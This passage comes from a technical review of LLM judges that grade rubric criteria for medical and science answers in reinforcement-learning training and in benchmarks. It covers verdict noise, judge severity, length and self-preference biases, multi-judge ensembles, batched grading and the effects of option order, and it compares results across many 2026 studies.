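The same model supplied the training verdicts and graded the test, which raises the problem described earlier for Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. For 100 HealthBench questions, human experts also compared answers from the two versions of the small policy, without knowing which was which. They preferred the answer from the version trained with the gate 72 times, preferred the other 9 times, and judged 19 pairs to be ties. This is better evidence than the HealthBench scores, though the preference is surprisingly large for a gain of 3.5 points.

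There is less evidence for science. $OneMillion-Bench, a set of professional tasks, includes 20 natural science test tasks in its global part and 20 in its Chinese part. The small policy gained 0.7 points on the global tasks and 10.6 on the Chinese ones, while the large policy gained 4.8 on both. Such uneven gains are to be expected with so few tasks.

Yin and colleagues also report that, with the gate, the training signal agreed with experts more than 95% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b on PRBench, wrong "met" and "unmet" decisions fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%. But the gate only drops criteria and leaves the verdicts on the rest unchanged. The gate, the experts or both set aside 16% of the items, which could lower the error by at most 16 points, to about 12%. Either the experts' labels or the judge's verdicts must have differed between the two comparisons, so the 95% is weak evidence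 of the gate's effect.

The gate added less than 3% to training time compared with a method that also collects five verdicts per criterion, but both require five times as much judging as a single verdict. The team ran the judge on 16 graphics processors, twice as many as it used to train the small policy. A decision model, which returns a probability instead of text, might find uncertain verdicts with less computation. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the probabilities from one such model, Jev, were well calibrated on HealthBench and on chemistry answers. When Jev gave a 70% probability that a criterion was met, human graders agreed about 70% of the time. A probability near 50% could flag a doubtful verdict after a single call, although it estimates what human graders would decide, not how often a judge's verdict would change.

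### Why 98% agreement can still be too noisy

More than 40% of the criteria were unstable while the small policy trained on HealthBench. Yin and colleagues call a criterion unstable if its average q(1 − q) is above 0.05, meaning two verdicts on the same answer disagree more than 10% of the time. A criterion reaches that threshold if one verdict out of five dissents on 5 of the 16 rollouts. The gate uses a different rule, so it keeps many unstable criteria whose differences between rollouts are large.

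Agreement was below 90% for 40% of the HealthBench criteria, so the average can't be above 96%. Those verdicts were therefore noisier than the ones Xie and colleagues studied, which had 98.3% agreement. This is partly because the tasks differ: a typical criterion in the mathematics rubrics checks whether a solution multiplies two equations and gets 12, which leaves little to interpret. The 98.3% also comes from only ten solutions.

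The other part is that agreement doesn't take into account how much the answers differ. If two verdicts on the same answer disagree 1.7% of the time, the average of q(1 − q) is half of that, or 0.0085. Whether this is a lot of noise depends on the total variance:

| Share of verdicts that are "met" | Total variance | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.14 |

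In the last row, nearly every answer meets the criterion, and most of the few "unmet" verdicts are noise. The judge is exactly as consistent as in the first row, but φ is below the 1/6 that the gate requires. As policies improve, more of their rollouts meet the same criteria, so they move towards the last row.

GRPO can then turn a small error into a large advantage. Suppose four equally good rollouts should all earn 0.9, but one verdict flips and the fourth earns 0.8. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Training pushes the policy away from the fourth rollout as strongly as if it had been far worse than the others. Such errors partly cancel out over hundreds of training steps, so random noise should mostly slow learning down, but the gains from the gate suggest that the slowdown is considerable.

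*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same dependence on the answers. Zhu simulated a judge that gets 4.72% of verdicts wrong and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. It measures how consistently the criteria in a rubric rank the answers, not how often verdicts repeat, but both are lower when the answers are similar. On 180 real verdict sets for short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a KR-20 of 0.522 and a perfect answer key got 0.523, so the low value doesn't show that Haiku graded unreliably.

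A paper that reports reliability should also report how much the scores vary. *RubricsTree* (2026), which tests AI health assistants, gives both the variance of an item's score across repeated runs and the share of total variance that comes from real differences between items.

Noise matters much less when a test averages over many questions. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded a full set of HealthBench answers twice, on different days. Some individual comparisons between answers changed from a win to a tie or a loss, but none of the main measures changed significantly. In *Benchmark Factory*, where up to one verdict in six flipped, repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores, while differences between tasks explained 65–73%. Averages can still be too noisy to separate models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test for public administration, repeated its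 judging ten times and found uncertainty about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

### Steadier verdicts can be less accurate

Greedy decoding can reduce noise by making the judge more likely to repeat its verdict on the same answer. If it always does, q is 0 or 1 for every answer, so the noise term is zero and the formula gives a reliability of 1, even if every verdict is wrong.

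Yin and colleagues tested greedy decoding with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Its verdicts were steadier than with normal sampling at high reasoning effort, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower on both HealthBench and PRBench. A team that chose the steadiest set-up would therefore have chosen a much less accurate judge. Agreement also rose with reasoning effort, so part of the gap may be due to how much the judge reasoned rather than to greedy decoding.

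Other studies suggest that the loss depends on the judge and the task. In *LifeSearch*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict all three times on 94.5% of criteria, which rose to 98.0% at temperature zero. Gemini at temperature zero with low reasoning effort was the most accurate of the 11 set-ups, but it still got almost 16% of verdicts wrong. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement with human ratings hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that sampling several scores and combining them matched human ratings better than using one greedy score. Sampling also benefits from averaging in that comparison, but a team that used sampling in practice would average the scores too.

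The format of the judge's output involves a similar trade-off. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, asked judges for five verdicts on each criterion in medical and scientific answers. Judges were most consistent when they gave only a verdict. But policies scored highest in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict and then explained it, and in only three when it gave the verdict alone, though many of the gaps were small. Giving the verdict before an explanation was also the most stable format when the team told judges to be stricter or more lenient. Repeating the same prompt can't detect this kind of instability.

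## Which biases do judges share, and how much does the choice of judge matter?

The errors that remain after averaging a judge's repeated verdicts are biases. For example, judges' verdicts depend on the order of criteria and score options. Judges can also be too harsh or too lenient overall, prefer long answers, and favor answers from their own model family.

### Harsh and lenient judges

The clearest measurement of how harshly judges grade comes from school essays. Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analyses for *LLM Judges as Raters* before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen then scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points.

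Anyone who picks a judge by its correlation with human marks would miss these differences in severity. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, and a correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 200 points off every essay. The human marks came from online correction platforms and may not be the right standard, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them. On a second set of essays, in English, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much between the judges as between two trained human raters.

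Sunkavalli also splits the variation in the Brazilian scores by source (rounded here):

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60% |
| Judges' average severity | 17% |
| Judges' differing reactions to particular essays and topics | 15% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 8% |

Repeated judging reduces only the last 8%. If the shares were similar in GRPO, the 17% would do little harm, but most of the 15% would change which answer scores best.

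A judge's severity is most harmful when a score has to reach a threshold, such as the 7 points out of 10 that count as correct in FrontierScience. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's scores by its average error on 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing under the human marks. Such corrections also go out of date when a new version of the judge is used. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

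Essays aren't clinical answers, and a broad scale leaves more room for severity than the question of whether an answer names a drug. But judges also differ on clinical rubrics. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared the average scores that three models and physicians gave to the same answers:

| Task | Physicians | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
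|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 74% | 74% | 59% | 57% |
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 88% | 77% | 80% | 71% |

Claude was the harshest judge on both tasks but the most lenient on emergency cases from a Boston hospital. On those cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. A correction derived from one clinical task could therefore make scores on another less accurate.

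Judges of medical answers also err in different directions. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether the model's reply allowed for the missing information. On a sample of 50 replies, four judges accepted between 66% and 84%, while one clinician accepted 52% and another 70%. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, a jury of language models was stricter than clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average.

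### Longer answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long as another to the same question scored 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5 and ranked 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote each answer. This doesn't prove that the judges are biased towards length, because longer answers may contain more useful information.

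A test with padded answers distinguishes between the two explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies ways to reduce judges' biases, used 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three of its judges chose the padded answer more often than the shorter one. The same judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88–100% of cases, so they can recognise missing content and still reward padding.

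A fixed penalty per character, like the one OpenAI uses for HealthBench Professional, lowers the score for useful detail as much as for padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a similar adjustment but leaves any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, so a dangerous answer can't gain points by being short.

### Answers from the judge's own family

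Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank the other seven judges gave it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The judges weren't told which model had written which answer, and telling them slightly reduced the effect. Removing the rubric left it about the same, at 1.26 places. Judges therefore probably respond to style or content they would have produced themselves. This may be fair, since a model that gives weight to drug interactions will both mention them and reward other answers that do, and it may be right to do so. Physicians haven't finished reviewing these answers, so it's too early to tell.

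*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using coding tasks, where a program determines the correct verdict. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot, but when tasks were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

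HealthBench has no such program, so Pombal and colleagues compared 12 judges with the majority verdict of five of them. After they adjusted for how harsh each judge was overall, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The other ten judges ranged from −2.1 to 2.6. GPT-5's 4.6 points are more than the 1.8-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's length-adjusted HealthBench scores. The bias was stronger on negative criteria and on conversations about emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict can hide dangerous advice.

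Self-preference can also change a ranking. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, which ranked it second of four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which would rank it third. About two thirds of the gap remained after allowing for GPT-5.5's general leniency, though with only 50 conversations that could be due to chance.

Studies disagree about whether judges favor their own answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found that four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other families did. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four clinical tasks. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when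 judges compared answers directly than when they applied criteria, and Ansari's judges ranked eight answers side by side.

In GRPO, a judge may favor the rollouts closest to its own style, and training would then teach the policy that style.

### The same rubrics with five training judges

In *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the padding study of the same title), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training judge matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the rubrics from RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, changing only the judge between runs. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers on HealthBench.

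The full test in the table has 3,931 English conversations and allows answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The short test uses 1,000 of them and cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens, roughly 4,000 characters. The lengths are from the short test.

| Training judge | Full test | Short test | Average characters | Answers of at least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
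| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with length penalty | – | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

On the full test, training with the worst judge improved the untrained model by 3.9 points, and training with the best judge improved it by a further 4.3 points. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much as whether the model was trained at all.

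The ranking of the judges also depends on the length limit for answers. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge came third of five on the full test, but on the short test it hit the limit on nearly every answer and scored well below the untrained model. The Gemini-trained policy, which wrote the shortest answers of the trained policies without a penalty, came last on the full test and second on the short one.

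A length penalty during training more than halved the length of GPT-4o-mini's answers without lowering the score (the rise from 0.296 to 0.314 is within the margin of error). LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, also kept answers short, at 1,629 characters, with a score of 0.295. Much of the extra text evidently added no points on the short test, but the penalty might lower the score somewhat on the full test, where long answers are not cut off.

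GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, so Liu and colleagues had a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the saved answers. The DeepSeek-trained policy lost only 0.7 points, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 and an additional one trained with GPT-4o lost 5.1. The policies trained with OpenAI judges had apparently learned some things that mainly OpenAI judges reward. The DeepSeek-trained policy still beat the Gemini-trained one by 4.7 points, so the choice of grader doesn't fully explain the effect of the training judge. Some of that effect may be chance, because the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

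In science, the policies trained with the five judges scored between 34.5% and 40.6% on half of GPQA-Diamond, averaged over five training runs per judge. DeepSeek, nearly the best judge for medicine, was the worst here. But this half has only 99 questions. When the team tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders, scores ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%. These results are weak evidence that the choice of judge matters much in science.

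### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues then trained policies with two judges at once. Training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave 0.307, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek's alone. Averaging a good judge's ratings with a worse judge's can make the ranking of the rollouts worse.

Their better method starts from the probabilities behind each rating. A judge that answers "4" may have been certain, or may have found 3 almost as likely. The method reads the probability of each digit from 1 to 5, rescales the five so that they add up to 1, and calculates:

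expected rating = sum of (rating × its probability)

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

The expected rating can separate rollouts that would otherwise tie at 4. The reward is the confidence-weighted average of the two expected ratings, divided by 5.

Suppose the first judge puts all its probability on 4. Its expected rating is 4, its variance is 0 and its confidence is 1. The second judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The reward is:

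(1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.73

A plain average of the expected ratings would give 0.70, so the uncertain judge has slightly less influence.

In the last step, if the judges' expected ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points, the method replaces the rollout's reward with the average reward of the group's other accepted rollouts, so its advantage is zero. In the example, the gap is 1 point, so the rollout counts. If the second judge had been certain of a 2, the rollout would have had no effect.

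| Judges and reward | Better judge alone | Both judges | Both, ignoring disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Both pairs of judges produced better policies than their better judge did alone only when training ignored the disputed rollouts. The best policy kept its lead when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the policy trained with the best single judge. The two judges cost $4.46 for the training run, while GPT-4o cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy.

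The size of the gain is less certain. In a test of different limits with Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring 5% of rollouts raised the short-test score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273. Dropping so few rollouts seems unlikely to do such harm, so the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. When GPT-4o-mini alone set the reward and the pair only decided which rollouts to ignore, the policy scored 0.342, hardly more than without the filter. On GPQA-Diamond, the best combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, which isn't a significant difference.

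The filter can also discard a correct verdict. Under one rubric, nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the answer was that overriding it can be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored the answer 4.99 and a newer DeepSeek model scored it 1.96. DeepSeek applied the rubric correctly, but the policy gets no penalty for the answer because the filter discards DeepSeek's verdict.

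Most of these disputes occur because one judge grades more harshly than the other. In four training runs with two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the rollouts that the filter removed. Subtracting each judge's average rating before comparing ratings would probably leave fewer, more informative disputes.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and a filter that looks for disagreement can't detect the errors because the judges never disagree.

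Rao and Callison-Burch measured how far judges' errors are from being independent. They took 84 criteria, from essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, on which the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these criteria, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On HealthBench, judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected.

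An error here is a verdict that differs from the human label, but the human raters often disagreed with each other. They were split on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that several people had rated, so many of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear criterion. Still, the median verdict of a jury of judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member. Sending only the decision model's doubtful verdicts to one of the cheaper language models saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

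Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that a medical answer is safe. Afrasyab's four judges unanimously accepted 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 26% of those 31 and the more lenient one rejected 16%. Requiring a unanimous vote matched the stricter clinician's decisions about as well as using Grok 4.3 alone. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

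Some failures in training may have the same cause. On 132 HealthBench conversations about real emergencies, all five policies that Liu and colleagues trained with a single judge scored lower than the untrained model, and so did both of their filtered ensembles, which added a second judge. The drops were small, between 1.1 and 6.3 points, and the rubrics could be responsible instead of the judges.

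Training a judge on physicians' scores can correct errors that judges share. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 93 physician-scored answers to two of the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, and its agreement with physicians on other answers rose from 46% to 61%. An ensemble of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini reached 44%. Gemini alone reached 68%, about the same as the 67% agreement between physicians. On the other four tasks, the trained judge beat the ensemble on one and matched it on three. But a judge trained this way also learns its physicians' scoring habits, including any leniency.

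## Should criteria be judged one at a time or together?

With 16 rollouts per training question and a rubric of 20 criteria, a judge that grades one criterion per call needs 320 calls per question. Batched judging, in which the judge grades all 20 criteria for a rollout in one call, needs 16. The judge still returns a separate verdict on each criterion, unlike when it gives one overall rating.

### What batching saves

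Making 20 times as many calls costs less than 20 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive models judge 1,021 answers, once with each criterion in its own call and once with all the criteria together. The answers had about five criteria each, so judging the criteria separately took 4.9 times as many calls.

| Judge | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
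| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost comes from the judge's reasoning and explanations, and it has to write some of these for every criterion whether it judges them one at a time or together. Some providers also charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. This discount, called prompt caching, made it cheap to repeat the grading instructions. Without it, single judging would have cost 2.36 times as much as batched judging for Luna.

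Caching could have saved more money. The prompts put the criterion before the answer, so their text differed from call to call before the answer began, and each Luna call was charged full price for reading the same answer. Putting the answer first and the criterion last would probably let the provider reuse both the instructions and the answer.

The cost of judging criteria one at a time, relative to judging them together, rises slowly as the rubric gets longer. On dialogues with ten criteria, judging them one at a time took ten times as many calls but cost 2.47 times as much with Gemini. Batching should save more when the judge gives verdicts without much reasoning, because reading the answer is then a larger part of the work.

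### How verdicts in one call affect each other

When a judge grades a whole rubric at once, a verdict can depend on more than the answer and the criterion. A good overall impression may lead the judge to pass criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have studied it in human raters since 1920. The judge also writes its verdicts in order, so earlier ones can influence later ones, and it has to look for evidence on 20 criteria instead of one.

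Judges don't seem more prone to halo than people are. Sunkavalli measured how strongly each rater's scores for different traits of a school essay correlated after accounting for the essay's quality. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests directly whether a verdict depends on the other criteria in the call. Its judges graded HealthBench answers one criterion at a time, then up to ten at once. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, along with two other changes to the prompt:

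| Change | Same verdict | Conversations with no changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the whole rubric | 88.7% | 36% |
| Different order of criteria | 90.0% | 42% |
| Adding criteria from unrelated conversations | 89.2% | 42% |

Repeating an identical prompt changed at most 2% of verdicts. With ten criteria, that would leave about 82% of conversations unchanged (0.98^10), so random flips can't explain the 36%. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because the test set had only 50 conversations.

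Each of the three changes altered about one verdict in ten. Even criteria from unrelated conversations, which contain no information about the answer, had this effect. Many of the altered verdicts may therefore be borderline cases that almost any change to the prompt can flip, rather than the result of a halo effect.

Smaller batches didn't help much on HealthBench. Judging two criteria per call already changed 10.5% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, and judging eight changed 11.6%. Batch size mattered more on ResearchQA, where the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 4. The average score change grew from 0.20 points with two criteria per call to 0.36 with eight.

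Judging criteria together can change verdicts for better or worse. When Qwen3-32B judged the HealthBench criteria together instead of one at a time, its agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, but Qwen3-8B's rose from 72.9% to 77.3%.

The team also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the earlier text as it writes. In ten ResearchQA samples, Qwen3-14B gave 16.8% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while writing about the second. The team then trained the judge to assess each criterion as if it were the only one. A slowly updated copy of the judge is given each part of the analysis with only one criterion, and training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's.

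After this training, the 16.8% fell to 4.8%. The share of ResearchQA answers with identical scores in both modes rose from 23% to 52%. On HealthBench the share rose only from 34% to 38%, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve there. The trained judges also wrote longer analyses, which offsets part of the savings from batching.

### Accuracy and training in medicine and science

Zhang and colleagues tested batching during training on RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science. They combined two small policies with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, for eight settings across the two fields. The reference verdicts were majority votes of three stronger models, not expert judgments.

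Judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also lowered agreement between repeated verdicts in seven. Qwen2.5-3B marked criteria as met more often, mainly those in the first and middle parts of the rubric. This meant it correctly marked more of the criteria that an answer met, but also wrongly marked more that the answer didn't meet. The verdicts of gpt-oss-20b changed much less.

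A judge that says "met" too often gives many rollouts the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The table gives the share of such groups, with eight rollouts in each:

| Judge and policy | Medicine, single | Medicine, batched | Science, single | Science, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.4% | 10.4% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
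| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.4% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

With the small judge in science, a quarter to a third of the groups provided no training signal. This harmed the policies less than one might expect, probably because they could still learn from the other groups. Batched rewards produced the better policy in 6 of 16 comparisons. On average, batching lowered scores by 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and by 0.4 points with gpt-oss-20b. The largest drop was 3.9 points on ResearchQA, where scores with single judging had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. When Zhang and colleagues used a larger policy and judge, both with seven billion parameters, each method produced the better policy on two of the four tests.

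Newer judges may lose even less from batching. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three judges' verdicts with human labels on HealthBench replies and students' chemistry answers. Batching made no significant difference for any judge on either dataset, and the largest change was a gain of 2.2 points. But their HealthBench sample averaged only two criteria per answer and the chemistry answers about seven, so these results don't show what happens with 20 or 30.

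Their results on other tasks were mixed. Batching lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions, but raised both Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about 6 points on language learners' essays. Without batching, both judges had marked the essays too harshly. Batching made them somewhat more lenient, which helped here, although the same tendency hurt Zhang and colleagues' small judge.

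For medical and scientific answers of ordinary length, a strong judge can probably grade a whole rubric in one call without much harm, though long rubrics need more testing. Doing this with a small judge is riskier. Judging criteria one at a time still seems better for a final evaluation, where the extra cost is modest. Training requires many more calls, so a team may prefer to grade criteria together, and it can judge a few hundred answers both ways to check what it would lose.

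### Long records of an agent's work

The losses can be far larger when the judge has to read everything an AI agent did. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on research reports and on transcripts of coding work, neither of them medical. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50. The table shows how many points five of the judges gained or lost compared with single judging:

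| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 per call | Coding, 2 per call | Coding, 4 per call | Coding, 5 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3.7 | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

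The sixth judge, Qwen3.5-27B, graded reports slightly better with batching. A loss of 30 points on coding would leave most of these judges little better than guessing.

Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of evidence the judge has to find. Reports average 7,100 tokens and coding transcripts 49,400. To check that an agent read each file before editing it, the judge has to find every edit in the transcript and look for an earlier read of the same file. With five criteria in one call, it has to do several such searches at once.

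The coding figures are imprecise because Peng and colleagues ran this comparison on a fifth of their data, which contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria. A single wrong verdict on one of them moves the score by almost 2 points. For example, gpt-oss-120b lost 9.5 points with two criteria per call but gained 6.6 with three. Still, every judge lost points once a call contained four or five criteria, so batching does harm here.

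Medical answers are usually shorter than research reports, so the small losses on reports are the better guide for HealthBench. The coding results matter more for tests such as PhysicianBench, where a model works through health records in many steps. Batching is especially attractive there, because judging criteria one at a time means rereading a long transcript for each one. Peng and colleagues put the transcript before the criterion in their prompts, so prompt caching could reduce the repeated processing.

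Repeated voting improves scores too little to make up for such losses. With one criterion per call, taking the majority of up to nine votes raised scores by at most 1.2 points on reports and 4.5 on coding. For gpt-oss-120b, nine votes lowered the coding score by 3.6 points, because the model was wrong more often than not on a fifth of the criteria.

### The order of criteria and score options

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order in which they are listed can affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories and news summaries on several criteria at once, in varying order. In 58 of 60 tests, each covering one judge and one criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. For one judge, moving a criterion from its lowest-scoring position to its highest-scoring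 one raised its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The prompt asked for scores without explanations, so a judge that reasons about each criterion first might be less sensitive to order.

The order of the score options affects the judge's choice even when there is only one criterion. Xu and colleagues rotated the descriptions of the scores 1 to 5 so that each appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then pick every position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while gpt-oss-20b picked the first 27.8% of the time. The larger gpt-oss-120b showed almost no position bias. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but showing them two worked examples reduced the bias by about a third.

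Yes-or-no criteria may have the same problem. Five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with three. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options for every verdict to counter this.

These biases can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once using scores given with the options in their usual order and once using scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Ties may account for some of these changes, because whole-number scores often tie and averages usually don't. This would also explain why even gpt-oss-120b changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

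Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for the strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

None of this evidence comes from medicine or from training, but it suggests a precaution that takes little extra effort. A team that already collects several batched verdicts on each answer could shuffle the criteria between calls. It should use the same set of orders for every rollout in a group, so that any boost an order gives to all the rollouts cancels out. Separate random orders would add noise to the comparison.

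### A model of serial effects

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) measured how one verdict affects the next. Three judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch presented all 30 in one call, in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

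Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise without any influence between verdicts. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a good one has been accepted, the rest are slightly weaker on average. Li and Ding's statistical model allows for this by giving each proposal its own quality. In its simplest form:

log-odds of acceptance = quality + β (if the judge accepted the previous proposal) + γ (if the proposal comes first) + leniency of the batch

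The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of acceptance and the chance of rejection. β was negative for all three judges, meaning that they were less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of a halo. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also influenced by the two verdicts before the previous one. With its fitted values, a proposal that has a 50% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have a 26% chance if the judge had instead accepted the proposal just before it, and a 15% chance if the judge had accepted all three.

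The fitted models also predicted new data well. In 100 new batches, 34 of 36 measured probabilities of one verdict following another fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals.

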